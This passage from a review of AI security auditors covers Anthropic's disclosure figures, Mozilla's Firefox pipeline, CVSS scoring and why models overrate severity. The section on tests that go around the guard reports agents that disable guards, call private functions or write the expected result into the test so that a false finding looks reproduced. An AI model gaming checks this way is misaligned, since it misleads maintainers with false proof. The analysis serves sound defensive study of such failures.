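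Reading the code seems to be a weak way to check a finding. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), David and Gervais gave three models the source files containing six known flaws, and had a validating model judge every candidate by reading the source. Only six of the 54 attempts found the assigned flaw. The validator sometimes accepted a different flaw from the assigned one, and it could reject a candidate that resembled the right answer. Some of the other candidates may have been real flaws, so the experiment doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. The runs listed as Claude Opus 4.7 used the identifier of an older model, from May 2025.

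### Anthropic's disclosure figures

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without an independent check | 3,225 |
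| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate can be a crash or just a hypothesis. The firms reproduce each finding they receive, rate its severity and write up the confirmed ones. By November they had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic puts critical and high-severity findings first. The 94.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about the other 31,590 candidates. It also isn't a direct measure of what maintainers receive, because 63% of the reports were sent without the firms checking them.

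The rate also doesn't measure whether the models recognised guards. Anthropic's "true positives" include duplicates, as well as real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that isn't usually reachable.

A missed guard could easily end up among those unreachable bugs. Say a function overflows its buffer when it receives more than 100 characters, but every caller cuts the text to 50. A reviewer who tests the function alone will see it crash and may well mark the finding as valid. Li and colleagues would have called the same finding false in their project-wide scans, because the callers prevent the overflow. Their false discovery rate of about 92% and Anthropic's 5.8% come from very different tools and from different definitions of a false finding. The dashboard doesn't show how many of the 6,009 were unreachable.

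Anthropic uses this definition because the firms finish their review before a maintainer has seen the report, so nobody knows yet what the maintainer will decide to fix. Anthropic adds that a firm can misjudge a finding in either direction, and recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though lagging, measure of impact.

### Doubts about the counts

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings lists only 217 as fixed, with more than 1,650 marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, finds it odd that the validity rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% in the meantime, and suspects that the rate is never updated to reflect these later corrections.

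The suspicion is reasonable, but even if it is correct, the rate wouldn't fall very far. A duplicate describes a real bug, so it isn't a false alarm. A withdrawal may mean that Anthropic retracted the finding, but according to its glossary it can also mean that somebody edited an entry and gave it a new number. Even if all 419 withdrawals were false alarms that the firms had approved, the rate would still be about 88%.

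Reproducing a finding doesn't reveal whether it is a duplicate, since both copies pass the test, but duplicates matter to the people who receive them. In October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. The November dashboard shows 3,225. Anthropic explains that this total and two others fell after it withdrew some reported findings and identified many as repeats of its own earlier ones.

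The dashboard counts 629 patches, while the ledger has 217. In an earlier VulnCheck article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 421 on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 217 are those that also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. This makes the two numbers compatible but doesn't explain why 412 patched findings lack that status.

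VulnCheck sets the 217 against all 37,966 candidates, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix what nobody has sent them. Set against the 5,087 reports, 629 patches make 12%, which is still low. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May:

- Many reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication.
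- Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for the patch and probably misses some.
- Maintainers were already overloaded, and the new reports added to their work.

The first reason no longer applies to reports from the spring, but it may still apply to many recent ones, because the ledger grew from 2,736 findings in early September to 7,349 in November. Patches are also an imperfect test of false alarms. A maintainer may add a harmless extra check for a bug that no attacker can reach, and a real flaw may go unpatched for months because nobody has time to fix it.

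### Mozilla's results with Firefox

Mozilla's experience is better evidence for the optimists, because the people who judged the findings also maintain the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early audits in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla then built a pipeline in which agents write and run test cases. With Mythos, the pipeline found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

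In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says the pipeline had produced fewer than 15 false positives. Even if all of them belonged to the same batch as the 271 bugs, at most about 5% of that batch would have been false. Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and better ways of directing them, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The pipeline was already finding many serious bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model, so running the tests probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

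The logs also show a system-wide protection blocking attacks. JavaScript objects inherit behaviour from shared templates called prototypes. In earlier years, researchers had escaped from Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process that displays web pages, by tampering with prototypes in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla responded by freezing those prototypes by default, which closed the whole route instead of fixing one bug at a time. Its engineers later saw the agents try this route many times and fail. An auditor that only read code might have reported some of those attempts as flaws. Running them showed that they failed, whether or not the model had understood the protection.

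Mozilla normally treats a memory error as a high-severity vulnerability as soon as a testing tool detects it, without asking whether anyone could build a practical attack. This policy helps keep its count of false positives low. A project with narrower rules, such as curl, might class some of the same crashes as ordinary bugs.

### What a crash can settle

Memory errors suit this method because the test has a clear result. AddressSanitizer, the tool that Mozilla uses, reports when a program touches memory that it shouldn't. Reading past the end of a buffer is a bug in any program, so the test doesn't depend on Firefox's rules. Grinstead says that the agent is told to keep working until it triggers the tool.

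Other attacks need a different kind of oracle (an automatic judge of whether a test succeeded). *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system with oracles for several attacks, including running code on the victim's machine, reading arbitrary files and bypassing a login. These outcomes are nearly always unwelcome, so the same oracle can be used for many projects. The researchers still review the oracles by hand and warn that a demonstrated attack can fall outside the target's threat model.

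A broken permission rule has no universal sign, such as a crash, that a test can check for. When the invoice application shows an invoice to a warehouse worker, the application runs normally and the database returns the requested data. A test can record that the worker saw the invoice, but it can't determine whether the company allows that.

One of Mozilla's own bugs shows the same limit. A compromised sandboxed process could send any wallpaper image to the privileged process for decoding. That would be dangerous if the image decoder also had a flaw, but the privileged process shouldn't trust that input whether or not anyone has found one. Mozilla says this kind of reasoning is hard to automate.

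A competition can avoid the question of which flaws count as reachable by fixing the rules in advance. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest contest so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a team scored for a discovery only if it submitted an input that triggered the flaw through a given test program, so that program determined which flaws counted as reachable. In some rounds, the systems had to find flaws that appeared only after a particular change to the code. The change could switch on a feature and expose an old bug elsewhere, so the same faulty lines could count as a vulnerability after the change but not before.

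### Tests that go around the guard

Outside a competition, the agent that wants to confirm a flaw usually writes the test as well. It can then remove the protection without meaning to. For the invoice handler, the result depends almost entirely on how the agent sets up the test:

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Call `show_invoice` directly, on a test database that has no row policy | The invoice appears | The handler itself doesn't check ownership, which was already clear from the code |
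| Add the policy, but connect as the table's owner | The invoice appears | The policy may not bind the owner, which matters only if the live application connects that way |
| Log in as a customer of another company, on a full copy that uses the live application's settings | Nothing appears | The policy blocks this route |
| Log in to the same copy as a warehouse worker at the invoice's own company | The invoice appears | The company has to say whether its rules forbid this |

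The direct call is also the easiest test to write. A test database often starts empty, and an agent that creates the invoice table from the application's own definitions may never add the policy, because those definitions don't include it. The test then passes, the agent reports the finding as reproduced, and the maintainer receives a false alarm with what looks like proof. This is worse in one respect than an untested claim, because people reasonably trust a working demonstration more.

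The third test needs a control. If no invoice appears, the policy may have worked, or the test data may not contain invoice 4711. The agent should first check that the invoice's owner can open it. Even then, the test doesn't cover other routes, such as the nightly export.

Mozilla's few false positives came mainly from this kind of mistake. Grinstead says the agents changed a precondition, for example by enabling a setting meant for testing or by calling a private function. Telling an agent to keep going until the test succeeds may encourage such shortcuts, since turning off a guard can be easier than getting past it. Mozilla updates the pipeline each time it finds a new shortcut.

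The rules for testing a finding can't simply ban agents from changing the program, because a test for a sandbox escape assumes that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process. Mozilla puts this part of its threat model into a rule an agent can follow. The model may modify Firefox's code as long as the modified code runs only in the sandboxed process. The same edit in the privileged process would make the test worthless.

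This problem is well known in fuzzing, an older testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what crashes it. A library can't run by itself, so fuzzing one requires a harness that turns the inputs into function calls. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) cites earlier work in which as many as 94% of crashes were false positives. Two of its four principles deal with guards. A harness must call the library in a valid order with valid arguments, and it should use the public interface, because calling internal functions directly may skip the checks that validate input.

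These false crashes can be hard to recognise afterwards. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a crash in an image library that looks like a library bug but happened because the harness used the library incorrectly. A language model given only the harness and the list of function calls leading to the crash tends to attribute the fault to the library. To find the mistake, the model has to inspect the objects in memory while the program runs.

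Sometimes the test never touches the real code. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of exploits written by language models, sorts such failures into several types. In some tests, the model wrote the expected result into the test. In others, it built its own imitation of the flaw and attacked that, or checked for a sign of success that would have appeared anyway. All of these tests appear to succeed, so a reviewer who reruns them without reading them will conclude that the exploit worked.

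A useful report would therefore state how the test entered the program, which account it used and what it changed. If the invoice report stated that the test "connected as the table's owner", a maintainer could quickly dismiss the finding.

### What stricter checking costs

Stricter checks can also remove real flaws from an auditor's results. The imaginary auditor in the first section reported 90 real flaws and 990 false ones from 10,000 functions. Suppose it must trigger each flaw before reporting it, and that it succeeds with 80% of the real ones. Suppose also that faulty tests make it appear to succeed with 2% of the false ones. It would then report 72 real flaws and about 20 false ones, losing 18 real flaws it had already found. Precision would rise from 8% to 78%, but recall would fall from 90% to 72%.

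The losses compound when a pipeline has several checks. If their mistakes were independent, four checks that each keep 90% of the real flaws would together keep about 66%. The mistakes often won't be independent, since a flaw that is hard to trigger is probably also hard to explain to a reviewer.

The 80% is invented, and the true share depends on the software. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes a system for building proofs that web flaws are exploitable, gives a rough indication. From a sample of published advisories about real projects, it estimates that about half lacked such a proof. Projects that insisted on one would have rejected those reports, which suggests that a strict rule would exclude many real flaws. Many of them could probably be demonstrated with more work, which is what the system tries to do.

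Some flaws are hard to test however good the auditor is. *Antiproof* mentions software that needs special hardware or a login service run by another company. An agent has to imitate these, and a poor imitation can cause both false alarms and missed flaws. It makes sense to keep such findings in a separate category instead of rejecting them. Galea Curmi and Wilde let their reviewing model answer "uncertain", which could be used to mark these findings.

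Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits, the strictest test of whether an attacker could use a bug in practice. Its engineers reason that a failed exploit might lead them to dismiss a dangerous bug, and that their time is better spent finding and fixing more bugs. This works for Mozilla because it fixes its own code and wants memory errors gone whether or not attackers can use them. An outsider who sends reports to volunteers can't assume they will feel the same way.

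Checking also takes computation. In the experiment by David and Gervais, the validating model accounted for 29% to 40% of each model's estimated cost, and it only read source code. Building the software and running tests would add to that. The Apache Software Foundation controls the cost of its audit pipeline with three tiers of models. A cheap model filters large amounts of code, a medium one lists what the code contains, and the most expensive one does the analysis that needs real reasoning. This saves money, but the cheap model may filter out a flaw before the expensive one can analyze it.

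Anthropic says human review is still the bottleneck, and that it and the firms have confirmed many bugs they haven't had the capacity to report. Cornelißen helps run a much smaller programme, KIberschutz, which checks every finding and attaches evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with the 12% for Anthropic's reports. Cornelißen attributes the higher rate to the checking, though the projects may also have been easier to work with and may have had more time to fix the bugs. Cornelißen says the checking also limits how many findings the programme can handle.

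## How severity is scored and calibration measured

Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, so a finding that passes every check still needs one. To show that AI auditors overrate severity, a researcher needs a scale, a reference rating and a way to count errors. People dispute the scale and the reference rating, and some common ways of counting errors don't distinguish overrating from underrating.

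### The formula behind a CVSS score

Most published ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the non-profit FIRST maintains. Version 3.1 has eight base metrics, and a rater chooses a value for each.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
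| Privileges Required | What access the attacker already needs | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for Low and High if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm spreads to something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How much the attacker can read, alter or shut down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

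With Scope Unchanged, the calculation is:

```
exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction
harm           = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
impact         = 6.42 × harm
score          = exploitability + impact
```

The score is rounded up to one decimal place and has a maximum of 10. An attack that does no harm scores 0. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

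The invoice application has a real flaw because its row policy separates companies but not the employees within one. A warehouse worker with an ordinary account can exploit it over the network, without special conditions or anyone's help. The worker can read all the company's invoices but can't change or delete them, so Confidentiality is High and the other two impacts are None.

```
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
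harm           = 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1                 = 0.56
impact         = 6.42 × 0.56                      = 3.595
score          = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5 (medium)
```

If only Scope changes, the impact becomes 7.52 × (harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (harm − 0.02)<sup>15</sup>, or 3.993. The weight for an ordinary account rises to 0.68, which makes the exploitability 3.110. The formula also multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08, giving 7.7, which is high.

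Scope is Unchanged here, so the correct score is 6.5. FIRST's specification covers almost exactly this case. A database that only one application uses counts as part of that application's scope, even if the database itself controls who sees which records. A rater might well choose Changed by mistake, since the invoices sit in a database with its own permissions.

This leak only lets an attacker read data, so its highest possible CVSS score is 8.6, which is below critical. The auditor in the first section that called it critical would therefore have been wrong under CVSS even if there had been no row policy.

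The severity bands are approximate, even though scores are given to one decimal place. To build the formula, a FIRST working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the weights until the scores roughly matched those levels. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values it considered high may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

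### Where a guard changes the score

A severity score covers exploitability and impact but not risk, which also depends on how likely someone is to attack a particular deployment and what its owner would lose. For example, FIRST leaves financial losses and danger to life out of CVSS.

A guard built into the product can affect exploitability or impact. If the invoice application had no login, anyone on the internet could read the invoices and the score would be 7.5. The login check lowers it to 6.5 by raising the privileges an attacker needs. If a guard blocks the attack completely, there is no vulnerability to score.

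CVSS leaves a guard out of the base score if only one operator has it. If a company that bought the invoice application adds its own policy separating departments, the base score stays at 6.5, because it describes the product in general and assumes a reasonable worst case across deployments. The company can calculate an environmental score, an optional adjustment for its own setup, and that score would be 0. An auditor that ignores an operator's firewall when working out a base score is following the rules, although the operator may see the result as inflated.

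Many people never make the adjustment. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who rate vulnerabilities with CVSS and found that only 55% used the optional scores at work.

It can also be unclear whose product a guard belongs to. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) asked organisations why their ratings differed from those in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). One reason was SELinux, a Linux security feature that limits what programs can do. A company that ships Linux with SELinux switched on may rate a flaw lower than the developers of the affected program, who can't assume SELinux is there, and both ratings can be correct.

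The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is moving away from relying on severity alone. CISA (2026) ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin in September, citing a directive that tells federal agencies to set priorities by evidence of exploitation and exposure as well as severity.

### Version 4.0 and the projects that refuse to score

CVSS 4.0 is meant to fix several metrics that raters found ambiguous. It splits Attack Complexity in two, adding a metric called Attack Requirements for conditions in the target system. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, User Interaction now has three values (None, Passive and Active), and raters assess harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. These separate ratings replace Scope.

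A severity score can still leave out local protections, because under the version 4.0 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the threat and environmental metrics default to the most severe assumption until someone fills them in.

Some projects publish no scores. curl's security team assigns one of four severity levels by discussion, and the security team for the Go programming language does much the same. The Linux kernel's developers don't publish a level. Stenberg's *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) argues that a single number can't describe a flaw in software that runs in billions of different installations. CVSS has no metric for a flaw that affects only a rare platform or an option that few people use.

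If a project leaves out the CVSS score, others can still add one. In late 2024 curl rated a flaw low, but CISA, which adds scores to CVE records that lack them, scored it 9.1, or critical. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA had changed it to 3.4 without explanation. The episode shows how far apart two scores can be when the rater knows little about the software. Some readers replied that this was CISA's mistake and not a fault in CVSS, which is partly fair.

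### Measuring the direction of errors

Suppose two auditors rate the same ten findings, and a reference rating exists for each.

| Finding | Reference | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Medium | Low |
| 2 | Low | High | Low |
| 3 | Medium | High | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | Medium | High | Low |
| 6 | High | Critical | Medium |
| 7 | High | High | High |
| 8 | High | High | Medium |
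| 9 | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| 10 | Critical | Critical | High |

Each auditor gets five right. Counting low as 1 and critical as 4, the usual measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by level | 50% | 50% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.6 levels | 0.6 levels |
| Misses of two or more levels | 10% | 10% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Overestimated | 50% | 0% |
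| Underestimated | 0% | 50% |
| Mean signed error | +0.6 levels | −0.6 levels |

Weighted kappa corrects for agreement by chance and gives larger misses more weight. Here the average miss is 0.6 levels. If each auditor's ratings were shuffled randomly among the findings, the average miss would be 1.08, so kappa is 1 − 0.6/1.08 = 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. (Some versions square the misses, which penalises large ones more.)

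The first four measures don't distinguish between the auditors, even though A would have maintainers rush to fix minor flaws and B would leave critical ones waiting. Only the last three show the direction of the errors. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each reference level received each rating, also shows the levels at which the errors occur. In A's matrix, the "low" column would be empty because A never gave that rating.

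Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models' ratings of over 31,000 flaws with the published ratings. Attack Complexity was Low for about 84% of the flaws, so a model that always answered "Low" would be about 84% accurate, and the best model was only 85% accurate.

Comparing levels also discards information. Scores of 6.9 and 7.0 count as a miss, but 4.0 and 6.9 count as a match. Feng and colleagues therefore measure the signed error in points as well as in levels.

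### Confidence is a separate question

An auditor can be sure that a flaw exists but unsure how serious it is, or the reverse. CVSS 3.1 has an optional metric for how certain it is that the flaw is real, but it lowers a score by at most 8%. An unconfirmed flaw scored at 9.8 would drop only to 9.1, which is still critical. Readers can therefore infer very little from a severity rating about the chance of a false alarm.

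Researchers judge stated confidence by comparing it with outcomes, using measures such as the Brier score and expected calibration error. Lower values are better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a flaw is real and the outcome, counted as 1 for a real flaw and 0 for a false alarm. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group findings by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of findings that were real, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

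If six of ten findings are real, an auditor that gives all ten 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.33 and a calibration error of 0.30. Giving all ten 60% lowers these to 0.24 and zero. An auditor that gives the six real findings 95% and the four false ones 10% has a worse calibration error, 0.07, but a better Brier score, below 0.01. Calibration error alone would therefore rank the 60% auditor first, even though its scores don't help a maintainer decide which findings to read first.

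Neither measure applies directly to a label such as "critical", because the label isn't a probability. An auditor would have to make a testable prediction, such as a 70% chance that the maintainers will rate the flaw high or above.

### How far human raters disagree

Wunder and colleagues randomly assigned each of their 196 participants four of eight vulnerability descriptions. They examined the Scope ratings for five of the vulnerabilities, and for each one about 60% of raters chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. Agreement was below 0.1 for all five, on a measure with a maximum of 1.

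Raters also split over stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script on a website and it runs in visitors' browsers. FIRST's examples count visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. About 30% of participants had never read the CVSS documentation. People who consulted it while rating did better, but years of experience made no difference.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Because that figure counts people, it makes individual ratings look less stable than they were. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward, which looks like noise rather than a drift in either direction.

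These results probably exaggerate everyday disagreement, because the researchers deliberately chose contentious types of flaw and participants had only short descriptions. But they suggest a limit on what to expect from an AI auditor. On flaws like these, a model that matched a reference 57% of the time would agree with it about as often as these people agreed with their own earlier answers.

Organisations also score the same flaw differently. Zhang and colleagues compared 44,180 flaws scored by both the NVD and another organisation, and the scores differed for about 61% of them. Many of those differences don't matter in practice. For example, the NVD, Red Hat and SUSE each published different metric values for a 2019 flaw in runC, a tool for running software containers, but the resulting scores of 8.6, 7.7 and 7.5 are all high.

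By one measure, agreement with the NVD improved after January 2025, as the share of organisations whose typical rating differed from the NVD's in at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%. However, this measure treats a missing NVD score as agreement. If the NVD scored a smaller share of flaws in the later period, the figure would have fallen even if actual agreement hadn't improved.

### Whose rating should be the reference

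Reporters know the attack best, but they have a reason to rate its severity high because bounties usually grow with severity. Vendors and maintainers know the software but have reasons to rate low. The NVD has no stake in any one product, but its analysts often have only a short description to work from. They told Zhang and colleagues that they may then assume the worst case.

The NVD's published comparisons include examples of this. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for PHP Group as of 01/10/2026* (2026), PHP's developers rated a flaw's effect on Availability Low, and the NVD changed it to High, giving the reason "No limiting factors for availability listed". That change alone raises the score from 5.3 to 7.5 for a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the network and that does no other harm. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026) includes a case in which the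 NVD raised all three impacts to High for similar reasons. The NVD does the opposite for Scope, choosing Unchanged when nobody has identified a boundary that the attack crosses.

When vendors and the NVD disagree on severity, the regression by Zhang and colleagues puts the typical vendor slightly below the NVD, and organisations that do security research lower still. This fits the NVD's habit of assuming the worst case. Zhang and colleagues write that vendors tend to rate about 1.2 points above the NVD, but that number compares vendors with other kinds of organisation and leaves out the regression's constant of −1.5.

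Whether a model's severity score is too high or too low can depend on the reference score. Feng and colleagues examined one report about an application that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. The bug-bounty platform Huntr published a score of 8.1, which the vendor and the reporter had agreed on, while the NVD gave the flaw 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored it 6.1, which is 2.0 points below Huntr's score and 2.6 above the NVD's.

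A reference rating can be doubtful even when researchers consider it obvious. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, discuss a bug in the desktop program of Nextcloud, a file-sharing service. Synchronising on Linux could open a private folder to every user of the computer. The published score was 9.1 (critical), with Network as the attack vector. Pan and colleagues consider Network clearly correct because the program shares files over a network. But the people who gain access already have an account on that computer, so a rater could choose Local instead, which would give 7.7 (high).

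A model trained to imitate one organisation's ratings may learn that organisation's scoring habits. Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing model that predicts CVSS metrics from descriptions and tested it separately against each organisation's ratings. Its accuracy on User Interaction fell by about 40% against the ratings of Wordfence, a WordPress security company. The NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Fluid Attacks as of 10/16/2025* (2025) rewards this kind of imitation by reserving the top grade for organisations that match the NVD's values at least 95% of the time.

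The best ratings to use as a reference depend on the question. To find out how much unnecessary urgency an auditor creates for a project, researchers should compare its ratings with those of the project's maintainers. To find out whether a model applies CVSS correctly, they need several trained raters who have the same information and explain each choice, as Feng and colleagues propose. Researchers could then count an auditor's rating as an error only if it falls outside the range those raters can defend.

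### Why reviewers mostly lower high ratings

Even with a perfect reference, reviewers can find "inflation" in an unbiased auditor if they check only the findings it rated most severe. Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 real flaws, 800 of medium severity and 200 of high severity. It rates 80% of each group correctly, 10% one level too high and 10% one level too low. Overall, 100 ratings are too high and 100 are too low.

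Now suppose reviewers check only the 260 findings the auditor rated high or critical, which include 80 medium flaws rated high and 20 high flaws rated critical. The reviewers will lower those 100 ratings, or 38%, and raise none, because all 100 underestimates are among the findings they didn't check. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The effect is stronger when serious flaws are rare, for the same reason that false alarms outnumber real findings when flaws are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 flaws were high, reviewers would lower only 20% of the same auditor's checked ratings. Critical is also the highest rating, so reviewers can lower it but can't raise it.

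Anthropic's reviewers start with findings rated critical and high, so they would lower some ratings even if its models made only random errors, with no bias toward high severity. They would also lower some of a human expert's top ratings if that expert's ratings varied as much as those of Wunder's participants. To show that an auditor inflates severity, researchers need a random sample of findings from every level, including low, and reviewers who don't know the auditor's ratings. If only the top ratings were reviewed, researchers would first have to estimate how much downgrading random error alone would cause, and count only the excess as bias.

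## How far AI severity ratings run high, and why

Feng and colleagues avoided that selection problem by testing models on reports of every severity level. The models tended to score flaws too high and almost never recognised a low-severity one. But the models were old, and they were rating flaws that people had found. Anthropic publishes figures on how newer models rate flaws they find themselves. Those ratings also run high, but how high depends on which findings are counted and whether a security firm or a maintainer checks the ratings.

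### Eight models and 240 bounty reports

The 240 reports came from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Such reports typically describe the flaw, give steps for reproducing it and end with the reporter's own account of the harm it could do. The models gave each report a CVSS score, which the researchers compared with the score the vendor and the reporter had agreed on.

The eight models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Feng and colleagues tried up to four prompts with each, making 30 combinations. The two best combinations got the severity level right for 49.58% of reports. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 39.17%, and a conventional classifier based only on word frequencies scored 42.92%. With 240 reports, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the best models were barely ahead of the classifier.

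The bias toward high scores was strong in some combinations and weak or absent in others. The share of reports scored too high ranged from 45.4% to 91.0%. The lower figure isn't evidence of bias, because CVSS scores go up in tenths of a point, so exact matches are rare and an unbiased rater would also score a little under half of the reports too high. At least one combination was close to balanced, scoring 47.9% of the reports too low.

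The results for low-severity reports are worse. With a worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low reports, and none used the "low" rating more than ten times. A model assigning ten "low" ratings at random would get about one right, so the models did no better than chance at this end of the scale. Seven of the eight used "high" too often, in one case 123 times when only 77 reports were high. They were less consistent about "critical", which one model used twice and another 46 times, when the true count was 43.

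Many of the errors were large. Even the most accurate combination was off by 1.58 points on average, and every combination was off by more than three points on at least 14.6% of the reports. Training the small models on about 4,000 other bounty reports raised the best of them to 56.25%. The researchers chose that training setup based on its results on the same 240 reports, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

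### Three misreadings

To find out why the scores ran high, Feng and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the published ratings for four reports. They picked three at random, and the fourth was the only report with a severity of "none". They found three mistakes, all of which push scores up.

Models can overrate severity by treating possible harm as achieved harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files on a server. The reporter added that an attacker could, for instance, plant login keys or a script for controlling the server. The published rating for Confidentiality was None, because the flaw itself doesn't disclose data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated it High. DeepSeek-R1's explanation was that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, and that running code would expose data.

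That reasoning has some basis, since an attacker who can plant a working script on a server can often read its files too. Feng and colleagues concede that CVSS doesn't define where a rater should stop following such a chain of consequences.

**The models treated severe harm as wider scope.** The CVSS 3.0 specification gives the example of a Microsoft Word flaw that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The harm is severe, but the specification rates Scope as Unchanged because Word and those files are under the same security authority. All eight models rated it Changed. As with the invoice flaw, that one mistake can turn a medium score into a high one.

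Wunder and colleagues found that human raters also disagree about Scope. A current frontier model answered the Word example correctly, although it may have memorized the answer from the specification.

**The models treated missing information as the worst case.** They often noted that a report was incomplete and then rated its severity higher. GPT-4o explicitly described its approach as conservative. A common gap is in reports about libraries, which may show that a function is dangerous but not whether an attacker could reach it over a network.

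The high ratings, too, are partly defensible. The CVSS user guide tells raters to assume a reasonable worst case for library code, and the NVD's analysts sometimes assume the worst as well. Models trained on published ratings could have learned to do the same, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Accuracy also varied by type of flaw in a way that fits this third mistake. Median accuracy across all models and settings was 62.5% for access control and 28.6% for unrestricted file uploads, where severity depends on whether the server will run the uploaded file. Most types had fewer than 20 reports, so the exact ranking of types means little.

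All three mistakes are plausible, and the researchers document them well. But the researchers didn't count how often each mistake occurred across the 240 reports, so we don't know how much of the inflation comes from each.

### A low rating as a claim of absence

Feng and colleagues attribute the overly high ratings to the same imbalance that makes false alarms easier to raise than to refute. A report can show one plausible attack, but it rarely proves that nothing worse is possible.

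Overlooking a guard can cause either error. The auditor raises a false alarm if the guard blocks the attack completely, and inflates the rating if the guard blocks only part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly notice that a warehouse worker can read the accounts department's invoices, but miss the login check that runs before the handler. It would then score the flaw 7.5 (high) instead of 6.5 (medium). A researcher counting only false alarms would record this finding as correct, even though the auditor missed a guard.

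The models in the Huntr experiment had only the report, so they couldn't look for guards. An AI auditor usually has the code as well, so it could look up some of what it doesn't know.

### Full reports and short descriptions

Earlier studies gave models the short descriptions in vulnerability databases, and their results look better. In the study by Jafarikhah and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the right value for about 79% of individual CVSS metrics. The study attributed many of the remaining errors to vague descriptions and recommended giving models more detail, such as working exploits. Huntr reports often contain such detail, but every combination of model and prompt got fewer than half of the severity levels right.

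These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a score depends on eight metrics. If a model got each metric right 79% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only 15% of flaws. But errors tend to cluster, and many don't change the severity level, so 79% accuracy per metric could be consistent with a wide range of accuracy on the severity level. GPT-5 is also newer than any of the eight models.

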